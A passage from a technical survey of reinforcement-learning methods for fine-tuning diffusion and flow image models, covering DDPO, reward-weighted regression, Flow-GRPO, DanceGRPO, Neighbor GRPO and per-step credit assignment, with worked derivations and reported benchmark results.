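Averaging replaces the importance ratio with its 16,384th root, which stays so close to 1 that it barely reweights the samples. If DDPO's code follows this convention, each update is nearly a plain REINFORCE step on slightly outdated images, and the root mainly determines when a denoising step stops contributing.

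Clipping limits updates on bad images much more often than on good ones. PPO clips low ratios for bad images and high ratios for good ones. In the calculation above, about 26% of ratios fall below 0.9999 but only about 3% rise above 1.0001, because the mean of the log-ratio is negative. *GRPO-Guard* reports an extreme form of this imbalance in Flow-GRPO, where many ratios at the last step fell below the clip range and none at any step rose above it.

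The ratio also depends heavily on chance. Ping and colleagues write the log-ratio for a displacement d of the mean as z · d / σ_t − ‖d‖² / (2σ_t²), where z is the noise drawn at that step. When θ rises to 0.05 in the two-step example, the second step has a ratio of 1.13. If the sampler had drawn z = −0.5 instead of 0.5, the ratio would have been 0.69 for the same change in the model. Ping and colleagues replace the ratio test with one on the KL divergence, which does not depend on the draw. The *λ-Controlled GRPO* method keeps the ratio but rescales it to a fixed spread at every step, after which ordinary clip ranges of 0.1 and 0.2 work.

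### Results with Stable Diffusion v1.4

All the main experiments of 2023 started from Stable Diffusion v1.4, an early model by present standards. Black and colleagues used the 398 animal categories in the ImageNet photograph collection as prompts for the two file-size tasks, and a list of 45 common animals for the aesthetic task.

DDPO raised the reward in all three tasks, and it is easy to see how from the samples. To make files smaller, the model removed backgrounds and smoothed what was left. To make them larger, it added sharp edges and high-frequency noise, which JPEG encodes poorly. Under the aesthetic reward, naturalistic pictures turned into artistic drawings, which fits the predictor's likely bias towards artwork. Black and colleagues chose the displayed models by hand, taking the last checkpoint before the images began to deteriorate. DDPO_IS did slightly better than DDPO_SF for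 the same number of reward queries. Black and colleagues attribute this to DDPO_IS making four updates per batch instead of one, which seems right, since the two versions otherwise differ little.

The paper gives most of these results as curves, but it has figures for one comparison with a method that does no training. Universal guidance takes the predicted clean image at each denoising step, runs the aesthetic predictor on it, and uses the predictor's gradient to steer the sampler. For the prompt "wolf", the average scores over 50 images were:

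| Method | Aesthetic score |
|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion v1.4 | 5.95 ± 0.03 |
| Universal guidance | 6.14 ± 0.05 |
| DDPO_IS after 20,000 reward queries | 6.63 ± 0.03 |

DDPO's gain of 0.68 is more than three times that of universal guidance, and far outside the standard errors, but those errors cover only variation between images, not between prompts or training runs. Black and colleagues tested only one prompt, "wolf", because universal guidance took almost two minutes per image, compared with four seconds for ordinary sampling. That prompt was on the training list, and universal guidance ran with settings recommended for style transfer.

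Another task was to make images match their prompts. No simple formula measures this, and collecting human ratings is expensive, so Black and colleagues used two other networks. They gave each image to LLaVA, a model that answers questions about pictures, and asked "what is happening in this image?" They then compared the answer with the prompt using BERTScore, which measures how similar two texts are in meaning. They chose its recall version, which rewards an answer for covering everything in the prompt. The prompts combined the 45 animals with three activities: riding a bike, playing chess and washing dishes.

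The images came to match their prompts much better. BERTScore rose only modestly, but Black and colleagues note that small changes in it can correspond to large differences in relevance. Some prompts, such as "a dolphin riding a bike", had never succeeded with the pretrained model. Black and colleagues argue that such a prompt would be unlikely to improve if trained alone, and that it improved only because learning carried over from other prompts. That is plausible, but BERTScore is a graded measure, so a picture of a dolphin without a bike could still have scored higher than a picture without a dolphin. They report no run on the dolphin prompt alone that would settle the question. Nearly all the images also became more like cartoons, although the reward did not specify a style. This may be because pictures of animals doing household chores are mostly cartoons in the pretraining data, or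 because LLaVA recognises simple drawings more easily.

The effects of training extended to prompts outside the training lists. For the aesthetic task, Black and colleagues tracked the average reward on 38 new animals and 50 everyday objects, such as a toaster and a coffee cup. The reward rose almost as much for the new animals as for the trained ones, and it rose less for the objects. The model from the prompt-matching task could also draw new activities, such as "a duck taking an exam", though the evidence for this is sample images. This generalization is useful if the reward captures what people want, but a drift towards artwork also extends to prompts where nobody asked for it.

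Black and colleagues mostly measured success with the same reward they trained on, and a method can do well on that test by exploiting a flaw in the reward function. In *Understanding Sampler Stochasticity in Training Diffusion Models for RLHF*, Sheng, Zhao and colleagues (2025) reran DDPO with newer rewards and scored the results on several measures. Training on ImageReward, with the sampler's standard amount of noise, raised that score from 0.32 to 0.84. It also raised three scores not used in training: PickScore from 20.69 to 20.89, the second version of HPS from 0.253 to 0.268, and the aesthetic score from 5.38 to 5.64. Training on PickScore raised ImageReward to 0.59. These figures are all for images from a deterministic sampler. The four scores all come from models of human judgement and may share some biases, but the result makes it less likely that DDPO's gains come only from quirks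 of one reward function.

### Reward-weighted regression

The main rival in the 2023 experiments was reward-weighted regression (RWR), which keeps the usual denoising loss. The model generates images, and the program scores them and discards everything except the finished pictures. It then runs ordinary denoising training on these, with a weight that grows with the picture's reward:

w = exp(β · r(x_0, c)) / Z

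Z normalises the weights. The experiments used β = 0.2, so one extra point of reward increases an image's weight by 22%. A simpler variant drops the lowest-scoring 90% of the images for each prompt and gives the rest equal weight. The two variants performed about equally well. Repeating the cycle of sampling and training makes RWR an online method, like DDPO.

DDPO reached higher rewards than both variants in all three tasks for the same number of reward queries. Black and colleagues attribute this to the variants' denoising loss. If that loss were an exact log-likelihood, exponential weights would approximately maximise the reward while limiting the KL divergence from the previous model. It is not exact, so that justification does not apply.

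Two other differences follow from the formulas and may matter as much. The weights in RWR are never negative, so the model still imitates its poor images, only less strongly, or ignores them in the simpler variant. DDPO subtracts a baseline from the reward, so it makes poor images less likely. RWR also discards the denoising path that led to each image and trains on newly drawn noise, whereas DDPO uses the noise the sampler drew while producing the image.

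DDPO and RWR differed in how often they collected new data as well as in their loss functions. DDPO collected 256 images per round and RWR 10,000, so over 50,000 reward queries DDPO could learn from its latest model's output about 195 times and RWR only five times. Black and colleagues chose these sizes to suit each method, since policy gradients require fresh data and RWR can work with older data. But fresher data alone could explain much of DDPO's lead.

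They tested this by splitting RWR's samples into more, smaller rounds. More frequent rounds helped up to a point and then made the results worse, and RWR did not reach DDPO's plateau at any setting. This is good evidence that round size does not explain the whole gap.

This test doesn't completely isolate the effect of the loss function, because Black and colleagues kept the number of updates per round constant. In the standard setting, each round of RWR made 400 updates on batches of 128 images, using each of the 10,000 images about five times. With only 1,000 images, the same 400 updates would use each image about 51 times. The decline with very small rounds could therefore come from overfitting to a small set of images, and RWR might have done better if smaller rounds had also had fewer updates.

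The amount of training per image also differed. DDPO computes a gradient at all 50 denoising steps of every image, or 2.5 million gradients over 50,000 images. RWR in its standard setting computes about 256,000, assuming the usual one random noise level per image in a batch. Plotting reward against the number of reward queries hides this tenfold difference. That comparison is reasonable when scoring is the main bottleneck, but less so when training is. With rounds of 1,000 images, RWR would also compute about 2.5 million gradients.

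RWR is also a fairly weak example of methods that train with a denoising loss. *Distribution-Based Regularization for Reward Fine-Tuning Diffusion and Flow Models* (2026) describes two later ones, FPO and AWM, which weight each image's loss by an estimated importance ratio and clip that ratio as PPO does. DDPO's advantage over the methods of 2023 therefore does not show whether training needs the likelihoods of individual denoising steps.

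## Adding randomness to deterministic flow samplers

DDPO relied on a sampler that adds fresh noise at every step. Many newer models, including Stable Diffusion 3.5 and FLUX for images and HunyuanVideo for video, use flow matching. Their usual ODE sampler is deterministic once x_T is drawn, so it provides no further exploration and its steps lack the densities that a policy gradient needs. *Flow-GRPO* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) and *DanceGRPO* (Xue, Wu and colleagues, 2025) solved both problems by replacing the ODE with a stochastic differential equation (SDE), which adds noise during sampling but keeps the distribution of states at each noise level the same.

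### From the ODE to an SDE

In the straight-line flow introduced earlier, x_t = (1 − t) · x_0 + t · ε, and sampling runs t from 1 down to 0. The network's velocity v estimates the average of ε − x_0 over all the images and noise draws that could have produced x_t. An ODE step of length h moves from x_t to x_t − h · v.

Let p_t be the marginal density of the noisy states at time t. Suppose each step of length h also adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation g_t · √h. The noise spreads the states out, so the sampler has to pull them back towards regions of higher density. The derivation gives the exact strength of this pull.

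1. Let s = 1 − t, so that s grows as the image gets cleaner. Under the ODE the states move at −v, and conservation of probability gives ∂p/∂s = ∇·(v p).

2. If the states instead move with an average velocity b (the drift) and receive noise of strength g, the Fokker–Planck equation gives ∂p/∂s = −∇·(b p) + (g²/2) ∇²p.

3. Because ∇p = p · ∇ log p, the noise term equals (g²/2) ∇·(p ∇ log p). The two equations therefore agree if b = −v + (g²/2) ∇ log p_t.

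4. The gradient ∇ log p_t is taken with respect to the image, not the parameters, and points towards higher density. Researchers call it the score. For a fixed x_0, the state x_t is Gaussian with mean (1 − t) · x_0 and variance t², so the gradient of its log-density is −ε/t. Averaging over the possible images gives ∇ log p_t = −ε̂/t, where ε̂ is the average noise given x_t.

5. The network's velocity already determines ε̂. Since x_t + (1 − t)(ε − x_0) = ε, it follows that ε̂ = x_t + (1 − t) · v.

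Substituting this into the drift and taking a step of length h gives

x_(t−h) = x_t − h · [ v + (g_t² / 2t) · (x_t + (1 − t) · v) ] + g_t · √h · z

where z is a standard Gaussian draw. (Liu and colleagues write the step length as Δt, which is negative during sampling, so √Δt in their noise term has to mean √|Δt|.) Everything before the noise term is the mean μ_θ of a Gaussian with variance g_t² · h, and therefore

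log p_θ(x_(t−h) | x_t, c) = −‖x_(t−h) − μ_θ‖² / (2 g_t² h) + constant

The stochastic sampler's per-step likelihood has the same form as the one in DDPO, so importance ratios and clipping apply without changes. Converting the deterministic sampler to a stochastic one requires no retraining, because the correction uses only the velocity the network already predicts.

The survey by Liu, He and Li gives the SDE with the velocity and noise terms but omits the score correction. A one-dimensional example shows the effect. If the training images are single numbers drawn from N(0, 1), the noisy states have variance V = (1 − t)² + t² and the exact velocity is (2t − 1) · x_t / V. With a constant g of 0.7 and no correction, the generated numbers have variance 1 + (π/2) · g², or about 1.77. With the correction, their variance is 1, matching the training data, though the match is exact only for a perfect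 network and infinitely small steps.

### Flow-GRPO

Liu and colleagues set the noise strength to g_t = a · √(t/(1 − t)), with a = 0.7, so the sampler adds most of its noise early, before the image's layout is settled. With steps of length 0.1, the fresh noise has a standard deviation of 0.66 at t = 0.9, 0.22 at t = 0.5 and 0.07 at t = 0.1. The formula is infinite at t = 1, so a program must use a finite value for the first step.

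For each prompt, the method generates 24 images with the SDE sampler, computes their GRPO advantages, and applies each image's advantage to all its denoising steps. The update uses the same clipped objective as DDPO and adds a per-step KL penalty. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium this way at 512 by 512 pixels. They trained only low-rank adapters, which are small matrices added to the frozen weights.

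Flow-GRPO uses 10 sampling steps during training and 40 at evaluation. Images from the 10-step SDE sampler have visible colour shifts and blurred details, but GRPO only compares images within a group, and all the images in a group come from the same crude sampler. Cutting the sampling steps during training from 40 to 10 made training more than four times as fast on all three tasks tested, with no loss in final reward. Using five steps did not consistently speed up training further and sometimes slowed it.

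The noise level a also had a useful range. On the text-rendering task, a = 0.1 gave too little exploration, so the reward rose slowly. Raising a to 0.7 sped up learning, but raising it further to 1.0 did not help. With still more noise, image quality fell so far that every reward was zero and training failed.

The main experiment used GenEval as the reward, with partial credit. For a counting prompt, for example, the reward was 1 minus the relative error in the number of objects. The test scores before and after training were:

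| GenEval category | Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | After Flow-GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Single object | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| Two objects | 0.78 | 0.99 |
| Counting | 0.50 | 0.95 |
| Colours | 0.81 | 0.92 |
| Position | 0.24 | 0.99 |
| Matching attributes to objects | 0.52 | 0.86 |
| Overall | 0.63 | 0.95 |

GPT-4o, OpenAI's general-purpose model, scored 0.84 overall. The comparison favours Flow-GRPO because its model was trained using the benchmark's own detector and prompt templates. Liu and colleagues removed the test prompts from the training set, including versions with the objects in a different order, so the model had not memorised the test. After training on 60 kinds of object, the score on 20 unseen kinds rose from 0.64 to 0.90. After training on groups of two to four objects, accuracy on groups of five or six rose from 0.13 to 0.48, though the model still failed on more than half the prompts.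 On T2I-CompBench++, which has different objects and relations, the score for two-dimensional spatial relations rose from 0.285 to 0.545, while the score for texture fell from 0.734 to 0.724. The model had clearly learned more than the quirks of one detector, but it improved mostly in the skills that the reward measured.

For text rendering, the prompts asked for signs with a given text. The reward was 1 minus the error rate (the number of character edits needed to correct the sign, divided by the length of the given text), with a minimum of zero. The average reward rose from 0.59 to 0.92. Liu and colleagues call this accuracy, but misspelled signs get partial credit, so 0.92 does not mean that 92% of signs were correct. In a third task, training on PickScore raised that score from 21.72 to 23.31.

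Both main results come from runs with the KL penalty. Runs without it reached about the same task scores but produced worse-looking images, as described in the section on over-optimisation.

Flow-GRPO also outperformed three other methods: supervised fine-tuning on the best image of each group, reward-weighted regression (RWR), and direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on pairs of better and worse images. The online versions of these methods replaced the model used to collect training data only every 40 updates. Fresher data may therefore explain part of Flow-GRPO's advantage, as in the comparison between DDPO and RWR.

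### DanceGRPO

Xue and colleagues applied the same SDE to flow models and a matching one to ordinary diffusion models, and trained video models as well as image models. Their settings differ from those of Flow-GRPO in several ways:

| | Flow-GRPO | DanceGRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Noise strength g_t in flow models | 0.7 · √(t/(1 − t)) | 0.3 at every step |
| Starting noise within a group | Separate for each image | Shared |
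| Samples per prompt | 24 | 12 |
| Sampling steps in training | 10 | 25 for FLUX and HunyuanVideo, 50 for Stable Diffusion |
| Steps used in the update | All | A random 60% |
| KL penalty | Yes | None by default |

With shared starting noise, all the samples for a prompt begin from the same x_T and differ only because of the noise added later. Xue and colleagues introduced this because separate starting noise made video training unstable and led to reward hacking (high scores for bad videos). Sharing the noise also has a statistical advantage, because the group mean estimates the expected reward from that particular starting state, whereas DDPO's running mean averages over all starting states. However, each group covers only the images reachable from one starting point.

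Xue and colleagues chose to train on a random 60% of steps after experiments with an image version of HunyuanVideo. Training on only the first 30% of steps, where the state is noisiest, achieved much of the gain but did not match training on all steps. A random 60% did about as well as the full set, with 40% less gradient computation.

When they used several reward functions, they normalised each within the group and then added up the advantages, so that a reward with a wide numerical range would not dominate. Training FLUX on HPS alone raised its HPS score from 0.304 to 0.372, but GenEval fell from 0.659 to 0.561 and the images looked oily. Adding the CLIP score, which measures how well an image matches its prompt, raised HPS less, to 0.343, but increased GenEval to 0.687.

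Xue and colleagues state that DanceGRPO outperforms baselines by "up to 181%". That figure comes from HunyuanVideo, whose motion quality score from VideoAlign, a learned scoring model for videos, rose from 1.37 before training to 3.85 after it. The baseline is the untrained model, not a rival method, and the motion score was one of the training rewards. The other VideoAlign reward, visual quality, rose by 56%. These percentages also depend on where the scale has its zero, which is usually arbitrary for a learned score. Human artists also preferred the trained models' outputs, on 240 prompts for FLUX and 200 for each of two video tasks. Their preference is better evidence of real improvement than the 181% figure.

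When Stable Diffusion v1.4 was trained on HPS alone, its HPS score rose from 0.239 to 0.365 with DanceGRPO, 0.297 with DDPO and 0.357 with ReFL, a method that backpropagates through the reward function. In flow models, a DDPO-style objective always diverged. Black and colleagues kept a running average of rewards for each prompt in DDPO, although Xue and colleagues describe the method as comparing rewards across all prompts. With more than 10,000 training prompts, few come up often enough for such averages to be useful. DanceGRPO avoids this problem by drawing a whole group of samples for each prompt.

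### Training with noise and deploying without it

Both teams trained on images from an SDE sampler and evaluated with an ODE sampler. For the pretrained model, the two samplers agree except for errors from the network and the finite step size. After fine-tuning, this agreement is no longer guaranteed, because the SDE's correction term converts velocity into score using an identity that holds only if v is the true average of ε − x_0 for some set of images. Reward training changes v without preserving that property.

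In the one-dimensional case, suppose training lowers the velocity by a constant k everywhere, which pushes the finished numbers upwards. With a = 0.7 and very small steps, their average rises by about 1.33k under the SDE but only 1.25k under the ODE. Training with the SDE and deploying with the ODE would therefore lose about 6% of the shift.

Sheng and colleagues bounded this gap in terms of the amount of noise, η, which is 0 for the ODE and 1 for the standard diffusion sampler. If the reward and the network's output vary smoothly, the difference in average reward between the ODE and a sampler with noise η is at most a constant times the larger of η and η². The constant is unknown for a real model, so the bound shows that the gap is finite but not how large it is.

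Their measurements are more useful in practice. They trained Stable Diffusion v1.5 with DDPO on PickScore, at η = 1.2, and compared the SDE and ODE samplers every 200 updates. Before any training, SDE images already scored 0.160 higher on ImageReward than ODE images, so fine-tuning cannot have caused that initial gap. It fell to 0.006 after 1,200 updates. The gap in PickScore, the training reward, shrank much less, from 0.115 to 0.090 after 1,400 updates, and was larger than at the start for part of the run. When training collapsed soon afterwards, the gaps jumped to 0.564 and 0.907.

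Somewhat more noise in training helped the deterministic sampler. After 200 updates on ImageReward, the ODE score was 0.84 at η = 1.0, 0.92 at η = 1.2 and 0.77 at η = 1.5. With FLUX and MixGRPO, which adds noise only within a moving window of steps, the gap between the two samplers' scores also shrank towards zero, and on ImageReward the ODE images scored higher than the mixed sampler's. The mismatch is real but seems small while training is stable, and a widening gap may be an early sign of collapse.

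### Leftover noise in the training images

Large steps create a different problem. A state at time t − h should contain noise of size t − h, because the network learned to denoise such states. Writing the SDE step in terms of the predicted clean image x̂_0 and the predicted noise gives

x_(t−h) = (1 − t + h) · x̂_0 + (t − h − h g_t² / 2t) · ε̂ + g_t · √h · z

Each step removes some of the old noise and adds fresh noise, but with large steps the two do not balance. With Flow-GRPO's schedule and an accurate noise estimate, a step from t = 0.2 to t = 0.1 leaves old noise of size 0.069 and adds fresh noise of size 0.111. These combine to 0.131, about 30% more than the noise level the network was trained on at t = 0.1. The last step, from 0.1 to 0, leaves noise of size 0.079 in an image that should have none.

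The reward function then scores grainy images. Some of the difference between two images in a group may come from the grain, and the model may learn to counteract noise that the deployed sampler never adds. Xue and colleagues found that noise strengths above 0.3 sometimes led to noisy images after training. They evaluated with ODE samplers, which add no noise, so the model had presumably learned to produce it. Liu and colleagues, however, saw no difference between 40-step SDE and ODE images, and their 10-step images were good enough for fast learning. The effect of the leftover noise probably depends on the reward. An object detector can still count giraffes in a grainy picture, but a model that judges fine detail may give it a misleading score.

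A sampler can avoid the excess noise by replacing part of the old noise instead of adding to it. If the fresh noise has size q, the old noise should have size √((t − h)² − q²), so that the total is exactly t − h. Coefficients-preserving sampling, or Flow-CPS, works this way. *AdaGRPO* (Bu, Ling and colleagues, 2026) credits it with eliminating the noise artefacts by tying the added noise to the flow model's own schedule. The last step adds no noise under this rule, so policy-gradient training has to leave that step out.

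### Ratios that drift below 1

The added noise also affects clipping. With Flow-GRPO's schedule, g_t² · (1 − t)/t equals a² at every step, so a given change in velocity always moves the mean of the next state by the same distance, h · (1 + a²/2) times the change. But the noise is nine times smaller at t = 0.1, late in sampling, than at t = 0.9, so the same change is nine times larger relative to the noise at t = 0.1.

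The previous section's calculation averaged the log-ratio over 16,384 coordinates. When an update moved the mean by 1% of the step's noise, the ratios fell on both sides of 1. Larger updates push nearly all the ratios below 1, because the averaged log-ratio's mean falls with the square of the movement while its standard deviation grows only in proportion to it. For a 5% movement, the averaged log-ratio has mean −0.00125 and standard deviation 0.00039, so about 99.8% of the ratios are below 0.9999 and fewer than one in a thousand are above 1.0001.

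With a clip range of 0.0001, the imbalance between good and bad images then becomes nearly total, and clipping no longer limits how far the model moves towards good ones. In *GRPO-Guard*, Wang, Liang and colleagues warn that this lets the model over-optimise its reward while clipping appears to be in force. They normalise the ratios at each step, so that the ratios centre on 1 with a similar spread, and even out the size of the gradients across steps. This makes the clip range effective again. The drift comes from the formula for Gaussian log-ratios and from averaging them, so it can affect any sampler with Gaussian steps, though it appears sooner when late-stage noise is small.

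### Exploring without an SDE

He, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Neighbor GRPO*, avoid all three problems by keeping the ODE sampler. They object that SDE sampling usually restricts developers to simple first-order solvers, which need many steps, and that it ties a reward for the whole image to small noise draws at single steps. Their method explores by changing the starting noise instead. It draws one base noise ε* and makes a group of G similar ones:

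ε_i = √(1 − κ²) · ε* + κ · δ_i

Each δ_i is a new Gaussian draw, and κ controls how different the starting points are. Most experiments use a κ of 0.3 or 0.5. Every ε_i is still standard Gaussian noise. The ODE sampler turns each ε_i into an image, and the program saves all the intermediate states and computes group advantages as usual.

The steps still have no density, so He and colleagues construct a substitute. At each chosen timestep, they pick one trajectory as an anchor and recompute its next state with the current network. They then assign each saved state x_i in the group a probability that falls with its squared distance from the anchor's new state x_θ:

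π_θ(i) = exp(−‖x_i − x_θ‖²) / Σ_k exp(−‖x_k − x_θ‖²)

GRPO's clipped objective uses the ratio of this probability to its value under the old network. At the start of an update, the gradient with respect to x_θ reduces to 2 · Σ A_i · x_i, because the advantages in a group add up to zero. In the earlier group of four images with advantages −1.41, 0, 0 and 1.41, the anchor moves in the direction from the worst image's state to the best one's. He and colleagues point out that SDE-based GRPO works similarly, since it moves the predicted mean towards noisy samples that scored well and away from those that scored badly.

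The substitute probability describes jumps between states that no trajectory makes, in training or afterwards. The images were therefore not sampled from it, and the importance ratio does not correct for a change in the sampling distribution as it does in DDPO. He et al. argue that the imaginary jumps approximately preserve the distribution of the ODE's states. Even so, the method is better understood as a rule for moving towards good samples, written in GRPO's notation, than as an exact policy gradient.

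Neighbor GRPO performed at least as well as the SDE methods on FLUX. When He and colleagues trained every method on HPS alone, it reached 0.379, compared with 0.356 for DanceGRPO and 0.371 for MixGRPO. BranchGRPO, an SDE method that splits trajectories into branches, also reached 0.379. Scores outside the training reward differed only slightly, and the results have no error bars. With three rewards and an eight-step solver, an iteration of Neighbor GRPO took 45 seconds, compared with 238 for DanceGRPO, partly because a few anchors represent the whole group in the update. In a study with 46 participants, Neighbor GRPO won 72% and 61% of the comparisons with its two baselines.

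The size of the neighbourhood affected the results. On the same HPS task, κ = 0.1 gave 0.357 and κ = 0.5 gave 0.379. With κ = 1, which makes the starting points independent, the score fell to 0.364, and most scores on metrics not used for training fell too. Xue and colleagues had given all the samples in a group the same starting noise and varied everything after it, while He and colleagues did the reverse. In both cases, comparing samples that stayed close to one another worked better than comparing unrelated ones.

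The SDE has nevertheless remained the common starting point. In 2026, Bu and colleagues built on Flow-GRPO, DanceGRPO and Flow-CPS. They generated one image per prompt with the ODE to judge how difficult the prompt was for the current model, then used the SDE to generate the group of training images for each selected prompt.

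## Dividing credit for the final reward among denoising steps

DDPO, Flow-GRPO and DanceGRPO score only the finished image and multiply the gradient of every denoising step by the same advantage. *Optimizing Stochastic Policy Geometry for Few-Step Flow Reinforcement Learning* (October 2026) still describes this as the standard approach. But the steps are not equally responsible for the result. If an early step fixes a layout with three dogs when the prompt asked for four, the later steps are penalized equally even if they draw those dogs perfectly. Credit assignment is the problem of working out how much each step contributed to the reward. Some methods do this by scoring half-finished images, but several use only the scores of finished ones.

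### What a step earns

Let V(x_t) be the value of a noisy state, meaning the average reward of the images that the model would make from it. (The prompt stays fixed, so the notation leaves it out.) A finished image has no randomness left, so V(x_0) = r(x_0). The advantage of the step from x_t to x_(t−1) is the change in value:

A_t = V(x_(t−1)) − V(x_t)

When these are added up over a trajectory, the intermediate values cancel:

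A_T + A_(T−1) + ... + A_1 = r(x_0) − V(x_T)

Together, the steps earn exactly the amount by which the image beat the average for its starting noise.

In the two-step example with trajectory 0.2, 0.4, 0.45, V(x_2) is the earlier baseline of −1.07. Finished numbers generated from x_1 = 0.4 have mean 0.4 and variance 0.01, so V(x_1) = −(0.4 − 1)² − 0.01 = −0.37.

| | First step | Last step |
|---|---|---|
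| Value before the step | −1.07 | −0.37 |
| Value after the step | −0.37 | −0.3025 |
| Step advantage | 0.70 | 0.0675 |
| Uniform credit | 0.7675 | 0.7675 |

Uniform credit for the last step is more than 11 times the step's advantage, and it can even have the wrong sign. If the last draw had produced 0.35 instead of 0.45, the reward would have been −0.4225 and the step's advantage −0.0525. Uniform credit would still have been 0.6475, because the good first step outweighs the bad last one, and the update would have made the bad draw more probable.

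### Noise without bias

Papers on credit assignment often present this as a basic flaw of uniform credit, which supposedly teaches the model to repeat bad steps. That is true of single trajectories but false on average. Under uniform credit, step t contributes

(r(x_0) − V(x_T)) · ∇ log p_θ(x_(t−1) | x_t)

to the gradient. The first factor is the sum of all the step advantages, and only one of them matters on average:

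- The advantages of earlier steps are already fixed when the sampler reaches x_t, so they act like a baseline and contribute nothing on average.
- The advantages of later steps average zero whatever x_(t−1) turns out to be, because V(x_(t−1)) is already the expected reward from there.
- This leaves A_t, the step's own advantage.

A lucky first step gives undeserved credit to good and bad last steps alike, and over many trajectories the effects cancel. (GRPO's clipping and its division by the standard deviation do change the average, but they would do so under any division of credit.)

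The price is noise. In the two-step example, the last step's term is 10z times its credit, where z is the noise drawn at that step. The step's own advantage is −0.2 · (x_1 − 1) · z − 0.01 · (z² − 1). Multiplied by 10z, it has mean 2 and variance 14.1 over all trajectories, including all starting values. Uniform credit adds the first step's advantage, which doesn't depend on z. Its product with 10z has mean zero and variance 137.5, which brings the total to about 152. Subtracting a better estimate of the expected reward removes more and more of this noise:

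| Subtracted from the reward | Mean of the last step's term | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2 | 498 |
| Average over all images, −1.51 | 2 | 264 |
| V(x_2), the average for the starting noise | 2 | 152 |
| V(x_1), the average for the state before the last step | 2 | 14 |

DDPO's running mean corresponds to the second row, and DanceGRPO's group mean, with its shared starting noise, corresponds to the third. In the earlier calculation, the last step needed roughly 3,200 trajectories. Subtracting V(x_1) instead of V(x_2) reduces that to about 300.

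Better credit barely reduces the first step's variance, from 13.8 to 13.5, because the last step hardly affects the reward. For a given starting value, about 96% of the variation in reward comes from the first step, so most of the variation that uniform credit assigns to the last step is due to the first.

He, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *TempFlow-GRPO*, measured a similar pattern in a real flow-matching model. They added noise at only one step of an otherwise deterministic sampler and recorded how much the PickScore varied, using 200 prompts with 24 images each. The variation was largest when they added the noise at one of the first three steps, and close to zero when they added it at one of the seventh to ninth.

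### Learned values

The most direct way to reduce this noise is to train a second network to predict V(x_t), as Fan and colleagues did in DPOK. Their network takes the noisy state and the prompt as input, and is trained to minimise the squared difference between its prediction and the reward of the finished image. The policy gradient then weights step t by r(x_0) − V(x_t).

This weight is the sum of the advantages of step t and all later steps. It removes the noise from earlier steps but not from later ones. In the two-step example, the last step receives its correct credit of 0.0675, but the first step still receives 0.7675. The variance of the whole gradient nevertheless falls from 182 to 32, almost as low as with the exact step advantages.

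The weight V(x_(t−1)) − V(x_t) would remove the later noise as well, but it depends more on the network's accuracy. A baseline that depends only on x_t leaves the expected gradient unchanged even if its predictions are wrong, but errors in the prediction for x_(t−1) do not cancel, because x_(t−1) is the action being evaluated.

On the prompt "A dog on the moon", adding the value network raised ImageReward from 0.86 to 1.51 and the aesthetic score from 5.57 to 5.60. With the value network, training on 104 prompts from MS-CoCo raised ImageReward from 0.22 to 0.55, and training on a set of 183 prompts raised it from 0.13 to 0.58. In Fan and colleagues' learning curves for the 183 prompts, value learning led to a higher reward in less time.

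The single-prompt gain is large, but it may not be due to per-step credit. Without the value network, DPOK's formulas weight every step by the raw reward, with no baseline. Subtracting even a constant average helps a great deal, as the second row of the table shows. Comparing the value network with DDPO's running mean would have separated the effect of per-step credit from the effect of having a baseline.

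Using learned values requires training a second network, but it doesn't require extra images. It assumes that the network can predict the final reward from a noisy array, which is hardest at the early steps, the steps that determine most of the reward. The DPPO results come from robot control, but they suggest that a value network for half-denoised states can do more harm than good.

A later method, VGPO, also uses values, turning the terminal reward into forward-looking values for the individual steps (*Anchoring Values in Temporal and Group Dimensions for Flow Matching Model Alignment*, 2025). It also includes absolute values in the advantage so that training does not stall when all the images in a group score about the same. The paper reports gains in accuracy and image quality on three benchmarks. Computing rewards for every step adds overhead, which the paper calls manageable if a separate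 server handles the scoring.

### Trees of trajectories

Another way to estimate the value of a noisy state is to complete it several times with different noise and average the rewards. Doing this separately for every state would take a lot of compute, so two methods arrange the trajectories in a tree, which lets them use the same finished images to estimate the values of many states.

*TreeGRPO* (Ding and Ye, 2025) starts each tree from a single noise array and runs a 10-step sampler. Most steps are deterministic, but within a short window each state produces several children by adding different noise. The window starts at a random step, with early steps more likely. With three children per state over three steps, a tree has 27 finished images. The method scores these images and computes GRPO advantages among them, then works backwards, giving each earlier branch a weighted average of the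 advantages below it.

*BranchGRPO* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) keeps noise at every step of a 20-step sampler. Each sampling path splits in two at the first, fourth, seventh and tenth steps, forming a tree that ends in 16 finished images. Because the images share their early steps, the sampler runs the network about 13.7 times per image instead of 20. Each branch receives the average reward of the finished images that descend from it, standardised against the other branches at the same depth.

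Averaging over descendants removes the noise from later steps, but neither method removes the noise from earlier ones. For example, a tree with two splits might produce four images that score 6 and 8 on one side and 2 and 4 on the other, with an overall mean of 5.

| Image's reward | Reward minus tree average | Reward minus average of its own side |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1 | −1 |
| 8 | 3 | 1 |
| 2 | −3 | −1 |
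| 4 | −1 | 1 |

The right-hand column estimates the advantage of the last branching step. Both methods use the middle column, apart from a scale factor. The image that scored 6 came from the worse of two draws, but its last step still receives positive credit because the first split went well. In their appendix, Li and colleagues analyse a version that subtracts the siblings' average, which would solve this problem, but the main method subtracts the average over the whole depth.

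Standardising each depth separately also gives a small difference in average reward at the first split the same weight as a large one. The first split has only two branches, so their standardised advantages are always the same two numbers, one the negative of the other. TreeGRPO standardises only the rewards of the finished images, so a small difference at an early split stays small.

Both papers also weight each branch in the averages by its probability under the model. The sampler already draws branches according to their probability, so a plain average gives an unbiased estimate of the value, and the weighting counts probability twice. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their weighted average is not strictly unbiased.

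The effect of the weighting depends on how the program stores log-probabilities. For an array of 16,384 numbers, the full log-densities of two siblings typically differ by more than 100, so nearly all the weight would go to whichever sibling received slightly less noise. If the program instead averages the logarithm over the coordinates, as implementations of Flow-GRPO do, the difference is around 0.01 and the weights are practically equal. Li and colleagues found little difference in HPS between the weighted average (0.363) and the plain one (0.361), which suggests that their weights are close to equal.

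Both methods performed well against DanceGRPO when trained on HPS alone:

| Study and base model | Method | HPS | Seconds per iteration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ding and Ye, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | Untrained | 0.273 | |
| | DanceGRPO | 0.356 | 173.5 |
| | MixGRPO | 0.365 | 145.4 |
| | TreeGRPO | 0.374 | 72.0 |
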